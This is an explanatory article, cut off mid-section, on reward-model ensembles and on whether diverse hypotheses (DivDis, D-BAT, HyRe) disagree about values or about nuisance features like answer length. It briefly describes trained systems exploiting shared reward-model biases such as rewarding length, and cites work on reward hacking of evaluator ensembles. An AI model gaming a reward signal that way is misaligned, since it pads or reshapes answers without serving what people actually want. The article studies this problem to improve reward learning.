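# Whether diverse learned reward hypotheses disagree about values or about style, length and other nuisance features

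## What reward hypotheses can disagree about

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's output by predicting how much people will prefer it. Developers use reward models when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. People compare outputs two at a time, and developers fit the reward model to their choices, then train the system further to produce outputs that score well. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was central to making InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, and many models since.

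People's choices between outputs seldom determine a single reward function. Several functions can fit the choices about equally well and still score a new output differently, and each is a hypothesis about what people want. Some methods deliberately learn several hypotheses and ask a person about cases where they disagree. This is a good use of the person's time if the hypotheses disagree about, for example, whether an honest answer is better than a flattering one, but not if they disagree about how much to reward a bulleted list.

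### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors picked the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment were enough to train it. With a language model, people compare two candidate answers to a prompt instead.

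A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 usually supplies the link between scores and choices:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this equation, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(x, y) is the score that the reward model gives to answer y. The left-hand side is the probability that a person who has read x prefers y₁ to y₂. The sigmoid function σ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Fitting the model means searching for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

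*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes a simple reward model, the weighted sum r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and answer, and η holds one weight per feature. The difference in scores between two answers is η · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]. Only the features on which the answers differ can affect the prediction, so a comparison can give information only about the weights of those features.

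### Why many functions fit

Some of the resulting slack is harmless. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes neither the differences between those scores nor the predicted choices, so there is no need to consult a person about the constant. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) takes the median score across several reward models, which would be meaningless if each model's scores were shifted by a different arbitrary constant. It therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

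The ambiguity that matters comes from features that the comparisons never vary, or never vary separately. Suppose the more honest answer was also the longer one in every training pair, always by the same proportion. A function that rewards honesty, a function that rewards length, and any mixture of the two would then fit equally well, and more pairs of the same kind would not tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formally describes how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data, for comparisons and several other kinds of feedback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that in language reward models this ambiguity can leave a spurious feature indistinguishable from one that matters.

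Which ambiguities remain depends a good deal on who or what wrote the candidate answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) studied two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to hold conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers independently from 21 language models, and the answers in a pair differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers with "diverse values", and those differed in content, such as environmental concerns, social justice, and optimism versus criticism. A reward model fitted only to PRISM has much less evidence about preferences on the topics that separate answers in Community Alignment, however many annotators took part.

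The general name for this condition is underspecification, which means that the data fit several hypotheses that behave differently on new cases. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A function that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background both classify those photographs perfectly, but they disagree on a photograph of a cow on sand.

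Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task on the same human preferences, varying only the random seeds in pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons for summarisation and for dialogue, the models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points or less at every model size. But when each model picked the best of 16 new outputs, two models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time. Held-out accuracy alone would not have revealed this disagreement. The rate of disagreement doesn't show, however, whether the models differed over anything a reader of the summaries would care about.

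### From disagreement to a question

The idea of collecting labels where several models disagree is older than RLHF. Christiano and colleagues adapted it by training an ensemble, a set of models for the same task, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. They sent people the clip pairs from a large pool on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made learning worse on some tasks. Ideally, they said, they would choose questions by the expected value of the information in the answer.

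The crude version is still in use. Liu and colleagues list the variance of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) among the common rules for choosing what to ask. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, uses the standard deviation across several small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model. These networks all use the same features, so what they can disagree about is limited before any training starts.

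*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) is a recent and more elaborate case. The language model produces 20 candidate answers for each prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the one it scores highest. When the votes split, an "oracle" provides the label; otherwise the ensemble does. To choose the pair of answers for the oracle, a randomly drawn member picks one, and the algorithm pairs it with the candidate for which the score difference varies most across members. In a single run on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO needed 18,300 oracle labels, compared with 27,300 for the closest competing method, and the two performed equally well on a test that corrects for answer length. Sending the same share of prompts to the oracle at random gave worse results, so the disagreement carried information.

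It carried information about the oracle, however, and the oracle was another reward model. The evidence from real people is weaker. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no significant gain from choosing human comparisons by ensemble variance, and on synthetic data the variance tracked the models' actual errors only weakly. In simulated control tasks with crowd-sourced human labels, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that no method did better with actively chosen questions than with random ones, though no method learned those labels well either way. Possible reasons include noisy annotators and ensembles that disagreed about the wrong things.

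### Values, nuisances and the line between them

Value-relevant ambiguity is uncertainty that the data leave open, that concerns something the people involved care about, and that would change which behaviour is best. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue for the condition about behaviour in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. Many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so asking questions to determine every weight can be wasteful. They choose questions that identify the reward only up to a class of functions with the same consequences, such as the same ranking of behaviours. The condition about what people care about is also needed, because a bonus for length changes the ranking by raising the longer of two otherwise equal answers. A test of behaviour alone would therefore count uncertainty about that bonus as value-relevant.

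A nuisance feature is a property such as length, format or image background that can predict the label although nobody intends the label to record it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) sorted the features of a well-known preference dataset into two "target features", helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler features" that a reward model might learn by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. In practice, however, nobody observes the true reward, and the result holds only for the distribution of answers on which it is checked. They also concede that length may appear relevant only because it correlates with features that are.

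No list of nuisance features applies in every case. Someone who asks for the capital of Peru wants one word, but someone who asks how to contest an eviction probably wants several paragraphs. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) traces length bias in reward models to the mistaken assumption that longer is better for everyone.

Feedback datasets differ in which stylistic features they favour. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, while annotators in PRISM and in HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, disfavoured them. In votes from Chat Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly three sets of human judgements favoured various traits, with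 zero meaning no preference. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in one set and 0.01 in another. These figures don't show whether annotators valued the formatting itself or whether it merely came with better answers. Someone has to decide for each setting whether a feature counts as a preference or a nuisance.

A feature can also count as a nuisance in some comparisons but not in others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a wrong answer and a correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. An older model rewarded the padding, and some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised it. The paper's stated target is that length should make no difference once correctness is held fixed, so that a wrong answer never scores above a right one because it is longer. This target doesn't require indifference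 to length in general.

### Two disagreements that look alike

Suppose one hypothesis rewards honesty and another rewards length, because the honest answers in the training data happened to be the long ones. They disagree about whether a short honest answer is better than a long misleading one. A person who judges that pair settles whether to reward honesty or length, which is important even though length is a nuisance feature. The cow in the desert is a case of this kind. The background is irrelevant to the label, but the right question to ask is still whether the label refers to the animal or the background.

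Suppose that both hypotheses reward honesty equally and heavily, but one adds a small bonus for length. They disagree about two equally honest answers of different lengths. The person's choice between those answers can change how much the system pads its replies, but not how honest it is.

Both examples involve length, but only the one that sets honesty against length also changes the weight on something people care about, depending on which hypothesis is chosen. That example belongs in the top row of the table below, and the small length bonus belongs in the bottom row.

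| | Hypotheses disagree | Hypotheses agree |
|---|---|---|
| **On a value-relevant matter** | A person's answer changes what the system does in a way people care about | No question goes out. This is fine if the shared view is right; if it is wrong, the problem stays hidden |
| **On a nuisance feature** | The question is wasted | No question goes out. This is fine if every hypothesis ignores the feature; if all of them reward it, the system will exploit it |

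A shared error is a mistake that all members of an ensemble make together, so their disagreement does not reveal it. It is worse than a wasted question, which uses up a label, because it produces no signal. This has happened with language reward models that all gave higher scores to long answers and lists.

In the simplest model in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), the error of judge j is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J judges and uⱼ is specific to judge j. If these parts are independent, the error in the judges' average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while their expected disagreement is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J. The expected disagreement therefore doesn't depend on the common error c.

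In an invented example, five judges with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. Five others with Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1 have ten times the disagreement and about a fifth of the error variance. No statistic computed from the same scores can recover c. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding an arbitrary quantity to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error requires an external check or a further assumption about how the errors arise.

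### An illustrative calculation

Many questions can fall in the bottom-left cell of the table even when the hypotheses disagree more about values than about nuisance features. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Let each hypothesis k score an answer as a weighted sum of its honesty h and its length ℓ:

rₖ = aₖ · h + bₖ · ℓ

One unit of either feature is the typical gap between two ordinary answers. Across the hypotheses, the honesty weight a has a standard deviation of 1 and the length weight b has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two vary independently. The hypotheses are thus more than three times as spread out on honesty as on length. For a pair of answers that differ by Δh in honesty and Δℓ in length, the variance of the score difference is

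Var(Δr) = (Δh)² · Var(a) + (Δℓ)² · Var(b) = (Δh)² · 1 + (Δℓ)² · 0.09

The answers in pair A are equally long and differ by 1 unit of honesty, which gives a variance of 1.00. The answers in pair B are equally honest and differ by 4 units of length, which gives a variance of 16 × 0.09 = 1.44. Selecting the pair with the highest variance means the person sees pair B, which leaves the honesty weight unexamined even though the hypotheses differ more about it.

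This happens because the variance grows with the square of the feature gap. Any length gap above about 3.3 units outranks a one-unit gap in honesty, and large length gaps are easy to produce because answers can always be made longer, while honesty has a limit. Rescaling does not help. If length is measured in half-units, the gap becomes 8 and the standard deviation 0.15, so the variance is still 1.44. Fisher information, the classical measure of how much a comparison narrows the estimate of the weights, has the same bias. It also grows with the square of the feature gap, as the formula in Liu and colleagues shows, unless the outcome of the comparison is nearly certain.

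How much the missed question matters depends on the average weights, which do not affect the variance. The variance for pair A is 1.00 whether the honesty weights follow a bell curve centred on 5 or on 0.5. If the centre is 5, practically every hypothesis favours the honest answer, so missing the question matters little. If it is 0.5, about three hypotheses in ten favour the dishonest answer.

The independence of the two weights also matters. If honesty and length had always risen together in the training data, the weights would be tied, so that every hypothesis with a high honesty weight had a low length weight. Pair B would still score 1.44, but a verdict on it would narrow down the length weight and, through it, the honesty weight, so the question would be worth asking. A rule that uses only the variance cannot distinguish this case from the independent one, where the question is wasted.

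The problem is worse when a method trains hypotheses to disagree. Some methods do this with a diversity objective, a term in the training loss that rewards hypotheses for predicting differently from one another, usually on new, unlabeled cases. A hypothesis can satisfy this objective by picking up a value that the others lack, but it can also do so by differing in a way that people don't care about. Adding a bonus for length is often enough. Lee and colleagues give an extreme case, a classifier paired with an "adversary" that outputs the opposite label on every new input. The two disagree on all of these inputs even though they rely on exactly the same features.

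## DivDis: training classifiers to disagree on unlabelled data

Lee and colleagues designed DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", to avoid that outcome. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data, pushes them towards different predictions on unlabelled data, and then uses a handful of new labels to choose one. The results are the strongest early evidence that training models to disagree can find alternatives that people would want to tell apart, but they come from image and text classifiers, not reward models.

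Ordinary training tends to produce a model that relies on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, and if that is the wrong feature, the model can be confidently wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy problem in which one feature determines the label and another merely correlates with it. The trained model is highly confident in a large region where its predictions are wrong, so a rule that selects uncertain cases for labelling never selects any from that region. Training more copies doesn't help if they all rely on the same feature. DivDis tries to train another hypothesis that makes different predictions there.

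### Training the heads

The method needs two datasets. The source data are labelled, like the photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The target data are unlabelled and include combinations that the source data lack, such as cows on sand. One neural network processes both. Most of it is a shared backbone that turns an image into numerical features. N small output layers, called heads, take these features as input, and each head is one hypothesis.

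Training minimises the following loss, in which fᵢ is head i and ŷᵢ is its prediction:

L = Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ Reg(fᵢ)

CE(fᵢ) = average of ℓ(fᵢ(x), y) over the source data

MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) ) over the target data

Reg(fᵢ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) ) over the target data

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss ℓ, which trains every head to fit the source labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same.

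The diversity objective, MI, is the mutual information between two heads' predictions. The term p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) is how often the two heads give each combination of labels across the target cases. The product p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) is how often they would give each combination if they were statistically independent, meaning that knowing one head's prediction would not help you guess the other's. This penalty is zero when the heads are independent and grows as their predictions become more dependent.

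Reg compares how often a head predicts each label on the target data with an expected frequency p(y). The developer chooses p(y), and the label frequencies in the source data are a natural choice if the target data is likely to have similar ones. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties, and Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most experiments.

Lee and colleagues show the effect on a two-dimensional problem where either coordinate of a point predicts its source label. The two heads first learn nearly the same function, so the classification loss falls while the mutual information rises. After roughly 100 training steps the heads separate, and each comes to rely on a different coordinate. With 20 linear heads, the heads spread across the whole range of straight boundaries that fit the source data.

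### Why independence and not maximal disagreement

A simpler diversity objective would reward the heads whenever their predictions differ. A head that reversed every output of another head would then earn a perfect score. This disagreement would satisfy the objective without separating any hypotheses that people care to tell apart, because the only new hypothesis is that the labels flip between the source data and the target data.

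Mutual information penalises this pair because each head's prediction determines the other's. The table shows the penalty for two heads that choose between two labels, when each head predicts each label half the time.

| Share of target cases on which the heads disagree | Mutual information (natural-log units) |
|---|---|
| 0% (identical heads) | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.13 |
| 100% (opposite heads) | 0.69 |

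The adversary therefore incurs the same penalty as an exact copy. In this balanced case, the loss favours disagreement on exactly half of the target data. At about the same time, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, in *Agree to Disagree*. Unlike DivDis, D-BAT encourages disagreement on every target case.

A head can satisfy the independence requirement trivially by calling every target photograph a cow, because a constant prediction carries no information and is therefore independent of all other heads. The regulariser prevents this by penalising a head whose label frequencies are far from the expected ones. Removing the regulariser lowered accuracy on the hardest group of cases from 82.4% to 77.5% in the main bird test described below, but changed it by less than one percentage point in two of the tests on photographs of faces.

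Even with the regulariser, heads with independent predictions may not represent different concepts. Suppose every source photograph is bright and half the target photographs are dim. One head could sort by animal, while another sorts by animal in bright photographs and gives the reverse answer in dim ones. Both fit the source labels, they disagree on half the target data, and the loss doesn't penalise the pair. That disagreement isn't worth asking a person about. Whether training finds such a pair or a more natural one depends on what the network learns easily, which the loss doesn't control.

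### Choosing a head with a few labels

Once the heads have diverged, DivDis ranks the target cases by the total distance between the heads' predictions, Σᵢ≠ⱼ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|. A person labels the top m cases, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them. The standard setting is two heads and 16 labels.

With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head is right on each disputed case, so labelling any such case shows which one. Labels on randomly chosen cases are less useful because the heads agree on many of them. In one experiment, a single label on a disputed case was enough to pick the better head, whereas random selection needed about 32 labels.

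Lee and colleagues also describe a way to choose a head without any target labels. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most affect each head's prediction, so a person can keep the head that uses the right part. This shows directly what the heads disagree about, which a count of disagreements can't do. It works when the competing features occupy different parts of the input, which is not true of honesty and length in a written answer.

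### Birds and backgrounds

The main test uses Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the original training data, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from the source data, leaving every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. A classifier could then get every training label right using only the background.

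Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. Random guessing gives 50%. On this measure, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, worse than guessing, because its members tended to follow the background where it conflicted with the bird. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%.

When Lee and colleagues also applied the selection step to the ordinary ensemble, its score rose only to 36.0%. Extra labels could not help much because neither network was a good bird classifier. The gain from DivDis therefore came mainly from training the heads to diverge, which produced a better classifier to select.

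On Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, DivDis with four target labels also beat two methods that train further on 128 labelled target examples. One method adds the examples to the training set, and the other uses them to refit only the network's last layer. DivDis had the further advantage of training on the unlabelled target images. The comparison shows that unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, provided the unlabelled data contain the right cases.

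The size of the gap on Waterbirds probably also reflects the networks in use in 2022. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that the image models DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP did not seem to pick up the background correlation in the ordinary Waterbirds data. An ensemble built on such models might score well above 34.8% without any diversity objective, although that study did not include the version with a perfect correlation.

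### What the hypotheses relied on

Accuracy shows that one head was good, but not what the other head had learned. Lee and colleagues examined this directly in a smaller experiment with three input features, each of which could predict the source labels. They measured how strongly each model's predictions correlated with each feature. Independently trained models all relied on a roughly equal mixture of the three, while DivDis heads came much closer to relying on one feature alone.

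Models that all rely on the same mixture of features will mostly agree, and when they disagree, the cause may be a small difference in weights that is hard to describe. Heads that rely on separate features disagree exactly where those features conflict, so labelling such a case shows which feature the original labels were meant to record.

The same pattern appeared with real images in the MNIST-CIFAR test. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the source data, a zero always accompanied a car and a one always accompanied a truck, while in the target data the digits and vehicles varied independently. The goal was to classify the vehicles, which are much harder to learn than the digits. Existing methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis reached over 75% accuracy. Grad-CAM showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

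### Where the gains were smaller

In all these tests, the experimenters knew about the rival feature. Results were weaker when there were more candidate features or when the rival feature came from ordinary data collection.

In one test, each input was a grid of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph from the CIFAR collection. In the source data, each image predicted the label perfectly. Lee and colleagues then measured how accurately the best head could classify by each image separately. With two heads, the best accuracy was 98.1% for digits but only 51.5% for CIFAR photographs, barely above chance. Four heads raised the accuracy for photographs only to 53.4%, while the upper bound for a network of that kind was 68.7%. If the label had been meant to record the photograph, more target labels would not have helped, because there was no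 good head to select. Lee and colleagues call the right number of heads crucial, and in this test they knew how many features there were.

This result is a reason for caution in preference learning, because two heads can be perfectly independent if one rewards length and the other rewards formatting, even if neither rewards honesty. The bird test has only two candidate features, so a head that does not rely on the background has little else to use but the bird.

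Chest X-rays were a more natural test. Many patients with a collapsed lung have already received a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC, the probability that an image with the disease scores higher than one without it, from 0.717 to 0.737. The improvement is small, but it helps with patients who still need a diagnosis. Lee and colleagues still had to know about the drains in advance, because they sampled the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain.

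The CelebA tests used four pairs, each combining a label with an unrelated attribute. DivDis won on three of them. It lost when the label was wavy hair and the attribute was high cheekbones, with worst-group accuracy of 67.1% against 71.9% for an ordinary classifier and 83.7% for the best competing method. Perhaps hair was already the easier feature to learn, so training the heads to disagree only lowered accuracy. The label closest to a value judgement was "attractive", paired with smiling. DivDis scored 68.5% on that pair and its best competitor 61.3%, a much narrower lead than the 24 to 26 points in its other two wins.

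The best result without a hand-picked rival feature came from tumour detection in tissue images. The labelled and test images came from different hospitals, and DivDis also used about 600,000 unlabelled images. It reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next-best method. The approach can therefore be useful when nobody has engineered the ambiguity, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures what the two heads disagreed about.

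### The target data decide which differences count

Far too many functions fit a set of labels to list them all, so DivDis compares functions only by their predictions on the target data. Two functions that give the same answer on every target case count as the same hypothesis, even if they differ elsewhere. Lee and colleagues write that the target set can be seen as "specifying the directions of functional variation that are most important to us".

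In the bird test, the researchers specified those directions very precisely. They used the original validation images as target data, in which each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. The mix rate, the share of target cases on which two concepts give different answers, was therefore 50%. Bird type and background were also statistically independent, so a bird head and a background head satisfy the diversity objective exactly. The images differed in many other ways, such as the bird's pose, but those differences did not predict the source labels, so they could not support a rival hypothesis. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) notes that DivDis works best when the target data are balanced in this way. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues,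 2023) measured drops in accuracy of up to 30 percentage points when they were not.

DivDis cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the target data. If all the target photographs also show cows on grass and camels on sand, the animal classifier and the background classifier make identical predictions, and DivDis treats them as one hypothesis. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a related result for methods that learn from several labelled environments. If the spurious relation does not vary distinguishably between environments, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

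Using DivDis to separate honesty from length would therefore require unlabelled pairs of answers in which the more honest answer is often the shorter one. Someone could collect such pairs deliberately only if they already suspected that the two features were confounded. A large and varied collection might include them by chance, but its answers would also differ in tone, formatting, confidence and much else. Many of these features predict people's choices to some degree, as with the 17 "spoiler features" that Revel and colleagues listed. People's choices are also noisy, so even the best hypothesis fits them imperfectly, and many more functions fit about as well. The source labels would then rule out far fewer nuisance hypotheses than they did with the birds.

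The bird results support the claim that a diversity objective can find separate hypotheses for a value and a nuisance feature if both predict the labels, the network can represent both, and the target data separate them. A few labels can then identify which one people meant. The results provide little evidence about whether the objective would find the value if nobody had prepared the target data to reveal it.

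### Moving from classifiers to reward models

Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who co-wrote the DivDis paper, later applied a related idea to reward models, but without the diversity objective. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams et al., 2024) reports that in early experiments diversity penalties could overpower the training data and produce ensemble members that were "diverse but inaccurate". Its method, HyRe, uses 100 heads, each of which adds the output of a trainable network to that of a frozen network with random weights. The heads fit the same preference data from different starting points, so they differ on new cases. HyRe then uses a few labels to give more weight to the heads that predict them best.

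Some of the resulting variation concerned values. Lee, Williams and their co-workers tested the ensemble on separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With equal weights, it was 50.9% accurate on harmlessness. Reweighting the heads with harmlessness labels raised this to 57.7% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 66.3% to 64.2%, so the heads differed on how to trade one against the other. But the range was narrow, since a reward model trained directly on harmlessness comparisons reached 73.3%.

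Disagreement was also a much weaker guide to which labels to collect. The HyRe paper used RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, to compare random selection with a rule that favours cases on which the heads disagree. After one label, accuracy was 84.3% with the disagreement rule and 85.3% with random selection. After 40 labels, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. A rule based on the ensemble's overall uncertainty did slightly better, at 89.8%. With the digits and vehicles, one label on a disputed case had been enough to choose between two clearly different hypotheses. The HyRe heads probably differed in many smaller ways at once, so a label on any one disputed comparison could not narrow the choice as much.

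## A proof that diverse hypotheses can all be wrong, and its tests

DivDis found a good bird classifier partly because its network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its target images combined birds and backgrounds in balanced proportions. Benoit and colleagues asked how much the diversity objective contributes by itself. They proved that diversity alone guarantees very little, then varied the network, the unlabelled data and the number of hypotheses in experiments with DivDis and D-BAT.

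### How D-BAT rewards disagreement

D-BAT trains its models one at a time. The first learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. The second minimises this loss:

L(h₂) + α · (average of A(x) over the unlabelled target data)

A(x) = −log[ p₁(0|x) · p₂(1|x) + p₁(1|x) · p₂(0|x) ]

L is the usual classification loss on the labelled data, α is a weight, and p₁(0|x) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0 for case x. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew a label at random from its own predicted probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99% confident that a photograph shows a cow. The penalty A is 3.92 if the second model is also 99% confident of a cow, 0.69 if it gives each label a probability of 50%, and 0.02 if it is 99% confident of a camel. The average penalty over the target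 cases can be close to zero only if the second model contradicts the first on every one.

Pagliardini and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. The correct labels for the target data are unknown, but if the correct rule is one of those that fit the labelled data, the first model's error can't exceed its disagreement with the most different such rule, so D-BAT searches for that rule. They also proved that when two binary features predict the label equally well and the first model uses one, the second will use the other, provided the target data include cases where the features conflict. In their own version of the test with digits and vehicles, D-BAT raised accuracy on the vehicles from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled images paired the digits with frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

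They acknowledge that badly chosen target data can introduce a new shortcut. If target cases are easy to tell apart from labelled ones, a second model can exploit that difference instead of learning another feature, as the head that reversed its answers on dim photographs did. The resulting disagreement satisfies a diversity objective without separating any hypotheses that people would care to tell apart.

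### Seven diverse hypotheses and no good one

A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training labels and still label new cases in any way. With two possible labels and 100 new cases, there are 2¹⁰⁰ labellings, more than 10³⁰, and a diversity method returns only a few of them. Benoit and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that, for any correct labelling of n unlabelled cases, there are 2n − 1 hypotheses such that any two agree on at most half of the cases and none is right on more than half.

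The following table shows this for n = 4, where the correct labels are + − + −.

| Hypothesis | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | 2 |
| B | − | − | − | − | 2 |
| C | + | + | − | − | 2 |
| D | − | − | + | + | 2 |
| E | + | − | − | + | 2 |
| F | − | + | + | − | 2 |
| G | − | + | − | + | 0 |

A and B disagree on all four cases, as do C and D, and E and F. Every other pair agrees on exactly two cases. Even someone who labelled all four cases would find no hypothesis that beats a coin toss. Reversing G would give the correct answers, but the selection step in these methods only picks a hypothesis and never reverses one.

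The rows come from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of pluses and minuses in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. The n rows and their n opposites make 2n labellings. Flipping all the signs in a column doesn't change how often any two rows agree, so one can flip columns until some row matches the correct labels. The other 2n − 1 rows are the hypotheses.

Benoit and colleagues put no condition on n, but the construction needs one. *Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* explains that Hadamard matrices exist only for n = 1, n = 2 and multiples of 4. With n = 3, at most three hypotheses can meet the proposition's requirements, not five. Whether a matrix exists for every multiple of 4 is an open question. The smallest unsettled case was 668 until August 2026, according to Cook (2026) in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026)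 describes how Levent Alpöge then announced matrices, found with the AI model Claude, for every unsettled case up to 2,000. For values of n below 2,000 that are not multiples of 4, trimming the next larger construction still leaves at least n/2 hypotheses that are diverse and no better than chance, so the proposition's lesson holds even though its exact count needs correcting.

The requirement that hypotheses agree on at most half of the cases is also looser than either method's loss. DivDis would penalise A and B because each gives every case the same label, and C and D because they are opposites. But C and E incur no diversity penalty, because each uses both labels equally often and they are statistically independent, yet each is right on only half of the cases. C and D fully satisfy D-BAT's diversity loss because they are opposites, and each of them is also right on only half of the cases.

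Larger ensembles aren't a practical solution. The Plotkin bound, a standard result in coding theory, implies that among 2n hypotheses this diverse, at least one must be right on more than half of the cases. That could mean training thousands of hypotheses to get one that is slightly better than chance. Benoit and colleagues also extend the proposition to tasks with more than two labels, when the number of labels is a prime q and the number of cases is a power of q. No hypothesis then needs to be right on more than 1/q of the cases.

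### What the network learns easily

Proposition 2 proves only that useless sets exist. One objection is that training a neural network doesn't produce arbitrary labellings, and Benoit and colleagues' own measurements support it. They used an agreement score to estimate how naturally a labelling suits a given kind of network. They trained two copies of the network on the same labels from different random starting points and counted how often the copies agreed on new cases. If the labels follow a pattern that the network learns easily, the copies should mostly agree.

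The table shows scores for networks without any pretraining. The CIFAR-10 task divides ten classes of photographs into two groups of five.

| Labelling | CIFAR-10 agreement score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds agreement score | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels on new cases | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
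| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The diverse hypotheses were far from random, and on Waterbirds they suited the network better than the correct labels did. But their accuracy was only a little above chance on CIFAR-10 and well below chance on the worst group in Waterbirds. Andrei Atanov, a co-author of the paper, had earlier found with other colleagues that networks can learn many labellings of CIFAR-10 that match no human category. So the reply addresses the literal worst case, but it doesn't restore confidence that one of the hypotheses is the intended one.

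Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet raised the Waterbirds accuracy to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis. The agreement score fell slightly, to 0.86 for both. Pretraining changed which patterns were easy to learn, and apparently made bird shape one of them.

A diversity objective therefore requires hypotheses to differ, but how they differ depends largely on the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. The same objective could lead reward models to disagree about values with one language model and about nuisance features with another. If length and formatting are the easiest features to extract from an answer, the hypotheses may differ over those alone. A language model that already represents honesty in an easily usable form is more likely to produce a hypothesis that rewards honesty. Benoit and colleagues worked mainly with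 images and didn't test reward models, though they expect their conclusions to hold for other data.

### Changing the network

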